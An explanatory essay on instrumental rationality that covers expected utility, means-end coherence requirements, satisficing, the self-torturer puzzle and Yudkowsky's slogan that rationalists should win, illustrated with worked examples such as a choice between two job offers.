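# Rationality as a standard of success: winning, expected utility, and what success is measured in

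## What does it mean to judge a choice by the goal it serves?

Instrumental rationality is choosing suitable means to one's ends. A traveller who wants to be in Glasgow by noon is instrumentally rational if she boards a train that arrives at eleven, but not if she knowingly boards one that arrives at two. Philosophers generally count instrumental rationality as part of practical rationality, the rationality of action and intention, and some hold that it is the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) points out that, if it is the whole, a person is not irrational to refuse to act morally when doing so would be a poor means to anything she wants.

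Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, gives the best-known mathematical form to the idea that a choice should be judged by the goal it serves. With or without the mathematics, the standard is relative to a goal. If the two o'clock train runs along the coast, it may be the right one for a traveller who cares more about the route than the time. Nobody can say which train is the better choice without knowing what the traveller wants.

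### Believing well and choosing well

*Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1*, a 2011 Harvard University course handout, sets out two definitions that the philosopher Thomas Kelly gave in 2003. A person shows epistemic rationality when she believes what her evidence strongly supports and refrains from believing what it makes improbable. She shows instrumental rationality when she takes the means to her ends.

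A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps to separate the quality of a choice from the quality of the belief behind it. A woman wants a gin and tonic more than anything else just now. She thinks the bottle in front of her holds gin, but it holds petrol. Her intention to mix it with tonic and drink it fits her desire and her belief, though on one view of reasons she has no reason to drink it, because petrol won't give her what she wants. The case leaves out her evidence about what the bottle holds. If the bottle has a gin label and an unbroken seal, her belief fits her evidence and she is merely unlucky. If it smells strongly of petrol, her belief is unreasonable, but her choice is still sensible given that belief.

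Neither verdict is about whether gin was worth wanting. The same entry describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His intention to press the button fits his desire. Most people will insist that he ought not to press it, but they object to his goal, and his choice of means is faultless.

Some philosophers regard epistemic rationality as instrumental rationality applied to belief. W. V. Quine described the theory of knowledge as a branch of engineering, the technology of truth-seeking. Eder and Huber (2013), in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, call the general view attractive and note that Kelly criticises it. Problem cases are easy to find. For example, someone has recorded a football match and doesn't want to learn the score, but a neighbour shouts it over the fence. Believing the neighbour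 serves none of her goals, yet her evidence supports the belief. The view may also be circular. *Unifying Epistemic and Practical Rationality* sets out the argument that if a theory of rational action has to appeal to rational belief, then rational belief cannot itself be a form of rational action. Many epistemologists defend the reduction anyway. The dispute can stay open here, because on either view a person can get her beliefs right and her choice wrong, or the other way round.

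### Goals wanted for themselves

People want many things only for what they lead to, and these are called instrumental goals. In *Nichomachaean Ethics, excerpts*, Aristotle arranges the crafts in chains, where bridle-making serves riding and riding serves strategy, whose end is victory. He also gives wealth and flutes as examples of things people choose for the sake of something else. He argues that the chain must stop at something wanted for itself, which is called a final goal. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and desire would be "empty and vain".

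The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) follows a chain of reasons to its end. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. If we keep asking why, at some point the only answer left is that something just is good. This argument concerns what is good, whereas a final goal is something a person wants, and Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against confusing the two. She separates the distinction between ends and means from the distinction between goodness that a thing has in itself and goodness that it gets from elsewhere. A woman may treasure her grandmother's ring for its own sake even though it is precious only because it was her grandmother's. What matters for judging her choices is that she wants the ring for itself.

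The regress argument shows that each chain of wanting ends somewhere, but it does not show that all chains end in the same place. Aristotle allows for several final ends, though he considers happiness the most final, and he accepts that people choose honour and pleasure both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. Someone with several final goals, such as friendship, knowledge and comfort, needs a way to weigh them against each other before a choice that helps one and harms another can count as serving her goals well or badly. Money would make the weighing easy because anyone can count it, but it is one of the clearest examples of an instrumental goal.

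### Good decisions and good outcomes

Aristotle thinks that people who know their final end are like archers with a mark to aim at. But an archer can aim perfectly and still miss because of the wind. Heckerman (2013), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, distinguishes good decisions from good outcomes, as decision analysts do. A good decision is consistent with the decision maker's preferences and knowledge, and a good outcome is one the decision maker finds desirable. Because of luck, a good decision can lead to a bad outcome and a bad decision to a good one.

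Heckerman used the distinction to compare ways of reasoning under uncertainty inside Pathfinder, a computer program that helps pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. He scored each method against an expert's probabilities for the diseases, given the same observations, and ignored the actual outcomes. He justified this by claiming that, for anyone who isn't all-knowing, consistently making good decisions is the best way to get good outcomes in the long run. That is plausible, but he gives no argument for it.

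Experienced poker players work on the same principle, according to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for managers. They make the play with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51 percent, and accept that it will often lose. They have a disparaging word, "resulting", for calling a play bad because it lost the hand. Psychologists call the same habit outcome bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 in an experiment in which 20 participants rated the quality of medical decisions. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment online with 692 people, showed the successful and unsuccessful endings to different participants, and found the same bias.

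The guide also cites business writers who go too far by calling outcomes irrelevant to the quality of a decision. A patient who can see a surgeon's record but not the surgeon's reasoning has little else to judge by. But once a judge knows everything the decision maker knew and wanted, the result of a single case seems to add no information about how well that person decided.

Heckerman's definition of a good decision includes preferences as well as knowledge, and the guide likewise lists "value competence", agreement with the decision maker's values, alongside getting the facts right. Judging a decision by its process instead of its results therefore still requires a goal, because a process is good or bad at achieving something.

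### A choice between two jobs

Suppose a woman has two job offers for the coming year. The safe job pays 60,000. The start-up pays 500,000 if it succeeds and 20,000 if it fails, and she puts its chance of success at 0.1, whether or not she joins. Decision theorists would set out her problem like this:

| | Start-up succeeds (probability 0.1) | Start-up fails (probability 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe job | 60,000 | 60,000 |
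| Join the start-up | 500,000 | 20,000 |

The rows are her options, and the columns are states of the world, which are conditions outside her control that affect what she ends up with. Each cell holds the outcome of one option in one state. The arrangement goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that its purpose is to separate belief from desire, since people have beliefs about states and desires about outcomes. Epistemic rationality therefore applies to the 0.1 probability, and her goals determine how she values the outcomes in the cells.

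The expected value of an option is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EV(A) = p(S₁) · v(O₁) + p(S₂) · v(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ) · v(Oₘ)

Here A is the option, S₁ to Sₘ are the states (exactly one of which is actual), p gives the probability of each state, O₁ to Oₘ are the outcomes of A in those states, and v gives the value of each outcome. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value.

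If value is just pay, the start-up scores 0.1 × 500,000 + 0.9 × 20,000 = 50,000 + 18,000 = 68,000 and the safe job scores 60,000, so she should join the start-up.

Now suppose value grows as the square root of pay, to reflect the idea that an extra thousand means less to someone who already has plenty. The safe job is worth √60,000, or about 245. The start-up is worth 0.1 × √500,000 + 0.9 × √20,000, or about 71 + 127 = 198, so she should take the safe job.

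Her beliefs, the rule and her ranking of the outcomes are the same in both calculations, since both scales put 500,000 above 60,000 and 60,000 above 20,000. Only the spacing between the outcomes differs. The start-up offers one chance in ten of a step up from 60,000 to 500,000 and nine chances in ten of a step down to 20,000, so it is the better option only if the step up is worth more than nine times the step down. The step up is worth eleven times as much when measured in pay, but only about four and a half times as much when measured in the square root of pay. The start-up is therefore the better option if its chance of success is above roughly 8 percent on the pay scale, or roughly 18 percent on the square-root scale.

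The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a more everyday version. A walker thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. She values getting wet at 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry at 5, and staying dry with her hands free at 10. Taking the umbrella has the higher expected value, by 5 to 4. If the values were 2, 4 and 8 instead, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella at home would have the higher expected value, by 4.4 to 4. Multiplying all the values by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which choice is better, because the gaps between the values stay in proportion. If she values only pay, for example, it makes no difference whether she counts it in pounds or pence.

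The formula does not determine which scale is right for the woman with the two offers. She, or somebody else, has to choose a scale before the rule can rank them. Using pay as the scale, rather than its square root, assumes that each extra pound is equally valuable to her. That assumption is probably false, so pay is not a neutral default.

Her goals already entered the problem when somebody decided what to write in the table's cells. The table leaves out the hours, the colleagues and whether she would enjoy the work. Thoma's *Decision Theory* reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce, under which a description of an outcome is incomplete if adding some further circumstance would make the person like that outcome more or less. By this test, a table of salaries is complete only for someone who cares about nothing but salary. Thoma's own example uses values that aren't salaries: a year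 living on a boat is worth 200 if the boat proves seaworthy and 20 if it does not, while staying at home is worth 100. At even odds, the boat has the higher expected value, 110 against 100.

Heckerman also could not score his diagnostic methods just by counting mistakes, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. A patient whose viral infection is misdiagnosed as cat-scratch disease takes unnecessary antibiotics for several weeks. A patient whose Hodgkin's disease is misdiagnosed as a viral infection may die of it. Prompt treatment gives a 90 percent chance of a cure, but the chance drops below 20 percent by the time major symptoms appear. His scoring method therefore used a decision maker's judgment of how undesirable each combination of true disease and diagnosis would be.

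### Three standards

On one view, rationality requires only that the woman's means and ends be consistent. Suppose she intends to earn half a million this year and believes that she will do so only if she intends to join the start-up. She is at fault if she keeps the first intention but refuses to form the second. She can correct this by deciding to join or by giving up the goal of earning half a million.

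Another answer is to judge a way of choosing by its results. On this view, the point of choosing well is to get what one wants, so a way of choosing that regularly leaves people with less of it is flawed, however orderly the reasoning. A long record of results might show that a way of choosing works, but one lucky year at the start-up would not.

The remaining answer is to maximise expected utility, using the formula above with v as the person's own scale of value. Utilities are the numbers on that scale, and many theorists derive them from the person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but lists four challenges to it: infinite value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. According to Thoma, its defenders often think it describes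 what it is to choose the right means to one's ends, "whatever those ends may be".

Expected utility theory appears to require both that a person's preferences be consistent and that she prefer the options that will on average lead to her ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory describes mathematical results that seem to make these a single requirement, since anyone with suitably consistent preferences can be described as maximising expected utility on some scale. But the entry also notes that there are many ways of having consistent preferences, and that perhaps not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's ends. A woman who takes a safe job and a woman who joins a start-up can both be consistent, each on her own scale, but their consistency does not settle whether either woman's scale measures what she is really after.

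## What does having a goal require of a rational person?

If the woman with two job offers is set on earning half a million but won't form the intention she thinks it requires, she is at fault whatever the start-up's chances and whatever her scale of value. Philosophers call the fault means-end incoherence. Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, states the requirement she breaks in roughly this form:

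Rationality requires that [if you intend E, and believe that you will achieve E only if you intend M, you intend M].

In Brunero's example, a swimmer intends to race tomorrow and believes that to do so she must intend to register online, but she doesn't intend to register. She can become coherent by forming the intention to register, by giving up the race, or by ceasing to believe that she has to register online, perhaps because the organiser tells her that swimmers can sign up at the pool.

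If the requirement were worded more loosely, sensible people would count as irrational. Someone who wants both to finish a paper tonight and to see a film's last showing will have to neglect one of them. According to Way's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that isn't irrational, so the requirement covers intentions and not mere desires. It also covers only necessary means, since a donor who posts a cheque to a charity doesn't need to put cash in its collection box as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a dentist who can't pull a tooth without causing pain. She has to intend to use her instruments, but she needn't intend the pain, because she will pull the tooth whether or not she intends the pain. Timing matters too, since a new doctoral student who knows that she must one day submit her final paperwork can leave that intention for later.

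We need very little information to judge that someone is incoherent. If someone intends to go to medical school, believes that she must take the entrance exam and doesn't intend to take it, we can see that something is wrong without knowing her chances or whether she would enjoy being a doctor. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, use this example to separate structural rationality, which is coherence among a person's attitudes, from substantive rationality, which is responding well to reasons. A reason here is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or a belief.

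### The problem of the bad goal

The simplest explanation of the swimmer's fault, that she is ignoring a reason to register that her goal gives her, faces a problem philosophers call bootstrapping. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, considers a man whose goal is to kill an innocent person. If having a goal gave people reasons to take the means, this man would have a reason to buy poison, and he would have created it just by deciding to kill. Raz thinks the man has no reason at all to buy the poison, not even a weak one that other reasons easily outweigh.

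In his 1983 book *Impartial Reason*, which Kiesewetter and Worsnip treat as one of the starting points of the modern debate, Stephen Darwall criticized an argument that people's reasons depend on their ends. The argument is that, because it is irrational not to intend the means to one's ends, a person who doesn't intend them must be failing to respond to a reason. In a case adapted from Darwall's, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, but doesn't intend to use one. Darwall agrees that Jo is irrational but denies that she is failing to respond to a reason, because her attitudes can clash with one another even if she has no reason to use the cleaver.

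### Which attitude does the requirement apply to?

Darwall's move leaves open how to state a requirement that Jo breaks. Two formulations look alike but differ in what they demand of her:

- Narrow scope: if you intend the end and believe the means necessary, rationality requires you to intend the means.
- Wide scope: rationality requires you not to combine intending the end, believing the means necessary and lacking the intention to take the means.

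On the narrow reading, a man who intends to kill and believes he needs poison to do it is rationally required to intend to buy poison. In *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, Way regards such cases as clear counterexamples to this reading. If the man comes to his senses and gives up the murder without ever intending to buy poison, it is implausible that he has failed to do something rationality required.

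The philosopher John Broome is the most influential defender of the wide reading, which is also the one in Brunero's formula. On this reading, the would-be killer's fault is his combination of attitudes, which he can fix by dropping the plan. Broome supports the reading with a parallel about belief, which Raz reports. Every proposition entails itself, so if believing something gave a person reason to believe whatever it entails, every belief, however silly, would be a reason for itself. It is better to hold that people ought not to believe a proposition while refusing to believe what follows from it, and to leave open which of the two they should change.

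Bootstrapping is harder for the wide reading to escape if some goals are fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes someone who intends to stay in power, believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival, and can't change either the intention or the belief. He can become coherent only by intending to kill his rival. If he ought to be coherent, and ought to do whatever is necessary for what he ought to do, then he ought to intend the killing. Michael Bratman replies that the reason to be coherent comes from the value of governing oneself, and that a man who can't revise his goal isn't governing himself in that matter, so he no longer has that reason. But a man who doesn't know that his goal is fixed, and who decides on the means after careful thought, still seems to be governing himself.

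Raz has an objection that doesn't depend on fixed goals. If a person has a reason either to drop an end or to take the means to it, then taking the means is one way of doing what the reason supports, so he has a reason to take the means. By this argument, the would-be killer has a reason to buy poison after all. Broome gives a counterexample to this kind of inference. A hungry man has a reason to stop his hunger, and he could do so by eating a sandwich or by killing himself, but few people would accept that his hunger gives him a reason to kill himself. Raz can answer that the hungry man does have such a reason, and that nobody mentions it because the reasons against are so much stronger. But a defender of the wide reading could then say the same about the would-be killer's reason to buy poison.

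Raz himself holds that an end gives someone reason to take the means to it only when there is good reason to pursue the end. On his "facilitative principle", someone who has an undefeated reason to do a thing, meaning one that stronger reasons don't override, has reason to follow any one of the plans that would make it possible, whether or not doing it is among their goals. He imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and has a two-year-old child. She has a reason to buy food for the child even though feeding the child is not one of her goals. The would-be killer has no reason to kill, and therefore no reason of this kind to use the poison.

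Raz thinks goals can still make a person's reasons stronger. Running a marathon on 20 August matters much more to someone trying to run one every day that month than to someone curious about what it feels like. But he thinks a goal strengthens a reason in this way only if the goal is worth pursuing.

Even when an end is worthwhile, it is hard to say how strong a reason it gives someone to take the means. In an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and he can't do so unless he accepts the commission. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review, so it is far from obvious that he ought to accept.

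Reasons that come from worthwhile ends don't explain the swimmer's kind of fault either. Way's encyclopedia entry describes someone who decides to go to the beach rather than the mountains, when both trips are worth taking. Before she decided, she had as much reason to look up trains to the mountains as trains to the beach. If she now does nothing about getting to the beach, she is irrational in a way that she wasn't before, although the merits of the two trips haven't changed. A man who decides, against his better judgement, to pursue an affair with his neighbour's wife and then takes no steps towards it seems irrational in the same way, though he had no good reason to start. Raz's principle is a plausible account of which means people have reason to take, but the fault of having a goal and doing nothing about it needs a separate explanation.

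### Are the three ways out equally good?

The swimmer could satisfy the wide-scope requirement by making any of the three changes. Some philosophers object that this makes the requirement too symmetrical. Suppose she is too lazy to register, so she persuades herself that registration is optional. She is now coherent, but only through wishful thinking. Mark Schroeder makes a similar objection about people who believe they ought to do something but don't intend to do it. One person follows her conscience and forms the intention, while another sees that she isn't going to act and gives up the belief that she ought to. Schroeder calls the second response the vice of rationalization, and complains that on the wide-scope reading it is just as good as following one's conscience.

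Way replies that complying with the wide-scope requirement is necessary for being rational but not sufficient. People also have to form and drop their attitudes on an appropriate basis, which the requirement was never meant to cover. A swimmer drops her belief about registration on evidence if she does so because the organiser has corrected her, but not if she does so because she can't be bothered to register. Philosophers need some principle about the basis of attitudes anyway, since a person can be irrational in believing something her evidence supports if she believes it only because it is comforting.

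Niko Kolodny has a subtler version of the objection. He thinks that a wide-scope requirement is genuine only if a person could reason her way out of the conflict in either direction. Reasoning has to start from an attitude, and the absence of an intention to register is not an attitude, so the swimmer can't reason from it to giving up the race. Way rejects this test as too strict. Someone may know that she ought to do something and not intend to do it, and she is incoherent even if she has no rational way to give up what she knows.

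Way's reply seems to me to be right about symmetry, but only because Way accepts that the wide-scope requirement is not the whole of instrumental rationality.

### Is there a separate instrumental norm?

Raz thinks philosophers have invented a special kind of rationality that doesn't exist. He imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car, knows that she can't buy it without making an offer, and has no intention of ever making one. She is irrational whether or not the car is worth having. According to Raz, the fault lies in how she is functioning as an agent, and she has no extra reason to make an offer. He argues that she fails to meet the ordinary standards of good deliberation. He compares a teacher who believes he ought to care about his teaching but doesn't with one who cares but won't write the comments on essays that he believes are essential. Raz sees the same failure in both teachers,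 although the first is weak-willed about an end and the second about a means.

This argument is not decisive. Carelessness can cause mistakes in both spelling and arithmetic, even though the two have different rules. Weakness of will might likewise lead people to break two different requirements.

Kolodny argues that an incoherent person always has an attitude she ought not to have or lacks one she ought to have, so no further rule against incoherence is needed. The would-be killer, for example, ought not to intend to kill. Critics object that this doesn't work when a goal is merely permissible. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a person who may go to the supermarket or stay at home, and whose evidence shows that she can't go without getting on her bike. If she intends to go but doesn't intend to get on the bike, each attitude is acceptable on its own, and only the combination is wrong. One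 reply is that intending to go is pointless for someone who doesn't intend to cycle, so she would always do better to drop that intention. But this assumes that she ought to be aware of what she doesn't intend, and people can overlook such things.

Kolodny also has to explain why a person feels she must correct her incoherence. He suggests that the pressure comes from her own beliefs about what she has reason to do. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry challenges this suggestion. A woman intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up the intention. Instead, she decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to kill her boss. She has gone against her own judgement, but she still seems to have satisfied a requirement that she was violating before.

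Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, accepts that there are genuine requirements of coherence but denies that any of them is instrumental. Knocking before entering a friend's room is what respecting the friend's privacy involves at that moment, not a tool for producing that respect. Sylvan thinks that much of what passes for means-end reasoning is like this, and that it is unified by acting for the sake of something one values. In Sylvan's strict use of "means", going to the park puts a person in a position to fly a kite but is not a means of flying it. Registering for a race is then probably not a means of swimming in it either. The disagreement with Brunero is therefore partly verbal. Brunero's formula needs only a belief about what one must intend, so the swimmer violates it whether or not registering counts as a means.

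Brunero defends a requirement of coherence by arguing that the swimmer's belief and intention can't both succeed while she doesn't intend to register. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the person carries it out. The swimmer believes that she will race only if she intends to register. If that belief is true, she won't race, and her intention to race fails. If she does race, her belief is false. The same holds for the would-be killer, and the explanation doesn't imply that he has a reason to buy poison.

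This account explains well what is wrong with the combination, whether the goal is bad, worthwhile or merely permissible. But it does not show that anyone has a reason to be coherent on every occasion. Way has suggested that incoherent people waste mental effort, because someone who intends an end keeps monitoring her progress towards it. That would give the swimmer a rather small reason to become coherent.

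### Stopping at good enough

Brunero's requirement concerns necessary means, but most goals can be reached in several ways, and having a goal doesn't by itself commit a person to finding the best one. Someone who intends to travel from London to Paris has to take some route, but it need not be the most efficient. Way observes in an encyclopedia entry that a slower route may be the rational choice if it lets her visit friends.

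Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, built a theory of choice on a similar idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He later called it satisficing. The chooser sets a level that an option must reach, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it. Suppose a tenant wants a flat that costs no more than 1,000 a month and is no more than 40 minutes from work:

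| Flat | Monthly rent | Journey to work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,150 | 25 minutes | Too expensive |
| Second | 900 | 55 minutes | Too far |
| Third | 980 | 35 minutes | She takes it |
| Fourth | 850 | 20 minutes | She never sees it |

The fourth flat is better in both respects, but she had stopped looking. She also never had to decide how many pounds a shorter journey is worth. If the first dozen flats had all failed, she could have lowered her levels, which Simon allowed for.

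A common response is that satisficing is just maximising with the time spent searching taken into account. Suppose the tenant could score flats from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and each viewing takes time worth 2 points to her. If the best flat so far scores r, one more viewing will improve on it by (100 − r)²/200 on average. At r = 60 the expected improvement is 8, so she should keep looking. At r = 80 it is 2, which only makes up for the time. Someone maximising expected value would therefore also take the first flat that scores above 80.

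The two procedures can look identical to an observer, but the maximiser needs much more before she can start. She has to combine rent and travel into a single score and know how scores are spread across the market. Simon argued that people usually lack such information and couldn't do the calculations if they had it. Satisficing is harder to defend when the options are already available. If an agent offers the tenant a choice between the third and fourth flats, and she would always like to pay less and travel less, taking the third serves her goals worse for no gain.

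### Goals that take time

Sergio Tenenbaum gives up maximising for a different reason. In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), he begins with actions that take time, such as baking a cake or writing a book. On his theory, as Brunero sets it out, the standard of success comes from the ends a person is actually pursuing, not from her preferences. Such pursuits can have gaps. Someone baking a cake may turn on the oven, check on the cat and then measure the flour, and she is baking throughout, though checking on the cat contributes nothing to the cake. A rational person takes some sufficient means to each end she is pursuing, and gives up an end when she realises she can't achieve them all. Tenenbaum thinks every other principle of instrumental rationality derives from these two requirements.

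The theory is most persuasive when applied to a puzzle from Warren Quinn's 1990 paper *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Neighbouring settings feel the same to him, so each week he prefers to take the money. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0.

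No utility scale fits his preferences. Setting 1 would need a higher utility than setting 0, setting 2 a higher utility than setting 1, and so on, so setting 1,000 would have a higher utility than setting 0. But he prefers 0 to 1,000. An expected utility theorist has to conclude that at least one of his preferences is irrational, yet accepting 10,000 dollars for a change he can't feel doesn't look foolish in any week. Quinn advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and sticking to it. It is hard to explain why he should stick to it, since he will still prefer one more turn when he gets there.

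Tenenbaum, who developed his answer with Diana Raffman, points to the man's longer-term goals. He wants to be richer, and he also wants a life without serious pain. The second goal is vague, and no single turn of the dial defeats it, so he does nothing irrational in any particular week. But if he turns the dial every week until he is in agony, he has failed to take sufficient means to a goal he had all along, and he has been irrational over the period as a whole. To avoid this he must stop somewhere tolerable, though many settings would do and the answer does not specify one. He need not give up his weekly preferences, but they are not the final standard, so he may refuse a turn that he would prefer to take. Writers who put off a book are in a similar position, since one more day's delay never ruins it.

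One of Brunero's two main worries about the wider theory concerns someone who decides to swim in a race and then does nothing about it. She is incoherent if she doesn't intend to register, but she doesn't yet seem to be pursuing anything. Tenenbaum can treat the period after her decision as an opening gap in a longer action, but if she never does anything, there is no such action for the gap to belong to. Brunero would let intentions set the standard alongside actions, which would be a modest change.

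The other worry concerns sufficient means. Patty, who chairs a philosophy department, wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. The only method she knows will work is blackmail. She refuses to use it and lobbies a committee instead, which may fail. She is knowingly passing up the one sufficient means to her end, but she isn't irrational. Tenenbaum would answer that her end is now to try to get the hire, and that lobbying is sufficient for trying. Brunero then changes the story so that Patty could get the post by collecting some paperwork from the mathematics building, but she has a phobia of the building and lobbies the committee instead. If her end is again only to try, she isn't irrational here either, which seems wrong. The first refusal rests on a good reason and the second on an irrational fear, but we can't detect that difference by checking whether Patty's means fit her ends.

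Coherence also doesn't measure how well someone has succeeded. A self-torturer who stops at setting 20 with 200,000 dollars and one who stops at 200 with two million may both have avoided serious pain, and they can both be coherent. To decide which of them did better, someone would have to weigh the extra money against the extra current. The swimmer faces the same problem if her race clashes with a football match she intends to watch. Once she realises that she can't do both, she has to give up one of them to stay coherent, but it can be either one.

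## Is rationality whatever wins?

Two self-torturers can be equally coherent while one does much better than the other, so we might judge a way of choosing by how well people do when they use it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, popularized this idea with the slogan "rationalists should win". An early version, "Rational agents should WIN", appears in his 2008 essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, now on the website Read the Sequences.

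In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor makes people rich if it expects them to turn down an extra thousand dollars. According to Yudkowsky, most decision theorists thought it rational to take the thousand, even though people who take it end up far poorer. He objected to calling a choice rational when it predictably leaves people worse off, and complained that philosophers had become attached to a "ritual of cognition". In a 2009 follow-up post, he described the kind of person he had in mind as someone who loses repeatedly, blames an unfair universe and takes comfort in having reasoned so well.

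He proposed that philosophers first find out which people tend to leave with the most money, and work out from that which choices are reasonable. The usual order is to decide which choices are reasonable and then ask whether reasonable people do well. He would give up even his own favoured theory, which combines probability theory with maximising expected utility, if it systematically earned less than an alternative because of the choices it recommended.

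Some readers took the slogan as a promise that anyone who called himself a rationalist would succeed at everything. Yudkowsky was already considering whether to drop it in 2009, and suggested "systematized winning" as one replacement. In December 2023, he restated his meaning more carefully, saying that how much a person is winning is a sanity check on how rational she can claim to have been, and that if she finds herself saying the winning strategy isn't the most rational one, she should check both her reasoning and what she means by "rational". This is a weaker claim than the slogan suggests, since repeated losses can be a sign of bad reasoning even if rationality isn't defined as whatever wins.

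### Winning and luck

Suppose a million people each buy a one-dollar ticket in a lottery that pays 500,000 dollars to a single winner. Another million people keep their dollar, and everyone starts with the same amount of money. After the draw, the richest person is a ticket buyer, although buyers lost an average of 50 cents each. Anyone who studied only the richest person would conclude that buying tickets is a winning strategy. A fair comparison has to include the other 999,999 buyers, who are each a dollar poorer than the people who didn't buy a ticket.

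"Systematized winning" is meant to exclude this kind of luck. A long record helps, but even decades of results can mislead. In a more generous lottery, with the same one-in-a-million chance but a prize of two million dollars, each ticket would gain a dollar on average. Someone who bought one ticket every day for fifty years would still have a 98 percent chance of never winning. If she never won, her record would look exactly like that of someone who had bought the bad tickets for fifty years.

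Another way to exclude luck is to judge choices by the results a person could expect when she made them. The expectation has to rest on evidence, because otherwise someone buying a lottery ticket could improve her choice just by convincing herself that she was about to win. With that condition added, this becomes the familiar standard of maximising expected utility, applied to epistemically rational beliefs. Under this standard, rational people are no longer guaranteed to end up ahead, even over a lifetime.

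Judging choices by their expected results may also seem to bring back the excuse Yudkowsky wanted to take away, since anyone whose plan fails can say that its expected results were excellent. Joe Carlsmith, in *On expected utility, part 2*, defends choices that will probably lose when the rare win is valuable enough, but he doesn't accept the excuse. He writes that a loss is still a loss, and that people who take long odds should keep trying to make losing less likely. They should also recheck their estimates. A trader who expected to make money in most years but has lost it five years running has good reason to doubt that expectation, while someone who keeps losing on generous lottery tickets has almost no reason to, because most tickets were expected to lose.

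### Rewards for being irrational

Defenders of the standard view of Newcomb's problem say that the predictor favours irrational people. Yudkowsky replies by distinguishing rewards for what people choose from rewards for how they choose it. He imagines one being that rewards people born with a certain gene. Another rewards people who choose by listing their options in English and taking the last in alphabetical order, but pays nothing to anyone who makes the same choice for a different reason. He agrees that losing out to either being would not count against a person's rationality. But the predictor cares only about which choice it expects, and anyone can make the choice it rewards. He concludes that a rational person never envies someone else merely for a choice, because she could have made the same choice herself.

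The lottery shows that this rule needs a qualification. People who didn't play may well envy the winner's choice of ticket, and any of them could have bought it, but nobody could have known which ticket to buy. The rule is plausible only for choices that a person had reason at the time to believe were better.

A harder case is a being that pays a million dollars to all irrational people and nobody else. If rationality is whatever wins, then whatever earns the million is rational, but the being doesn't pay rational people, so the definition contradicts itself here. Yudkowsky could set the case aside, since this being rewards a kind of person rather than a choice.

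Less fanciful cases are harder to set aside. When two drivers race towards each other to see who will swerve, a driver with a reputation for madness has an advantage, because the other driver is more likely to swerve. If we hold her reputation fixed, she gains nothing by actually being mad. But her reputation may depend on whether she is mad, and then her way of thinking affects her results apart from the choices it leads her to make. To keep the slogan, its defenders have to say which contests are fair tests of rationality, and they can't decide that by looking at who wins.

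### What is being won?

In Newcomb's problem, it is easy to tell who has won because we assume everyone wants money. Outside the puzzle, a woman who takes a badly paid job near her parents hasn't lost unless pay was what she wanted. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that someone who cares about other people should win their happiness, and someone who cares about the distant future should win that.

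Yudkowsky also refuses to let a theory of choice dictate his goals. The philosopher Vann McGee had argued that a person's scale of value must have an upper limit, because someone without one could be led to accept bets that together are certain to lose. Yudkowsky answers that he places no upper limit on the value of a longer life, and that his utility function "is not up for grabs". Changing his goals to rescue a method would be like deciding to prefer a thousand dollars to a million so that a favourite theory looked better. Whether or not his reply to McGee succeeds, it implies that winning is undefined until someone specifies a scale of value.

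Even with a scale, the slogan is little help in deciding what to do. Raemon, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, agrees that rationalists should win but calls the slogan "a bit of a trap" in *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*. People often win by copying their neighbours and working hard. If the teachers of a rationality course judged it by whether their students' lives went well, they would learn very slowly, because so many other things affect those lives, and the course might turn into general self-help. Raemon also worries that people who aim only at winning will adopt more or less random strategies, including false beliefs, and call them all rational.

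He would reserve the word "rationality" for the study of ways of thinking that reliably lead to true beliefs and achieved goals. He expects this study to be most useful when information is scarce and common wisdom isn't good enough, as in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic or when founding a company. But he warns that it may take years and never be worth the effort.

One commenter, a self-described trader, replies that if copying the neighbours works, then copying them is rational. He thinks a large part of rationality is working out whom to copy and when. He also thinks people can avoid the problem of slow feedback by practising in fields such as poker and trading, where results come quickly.

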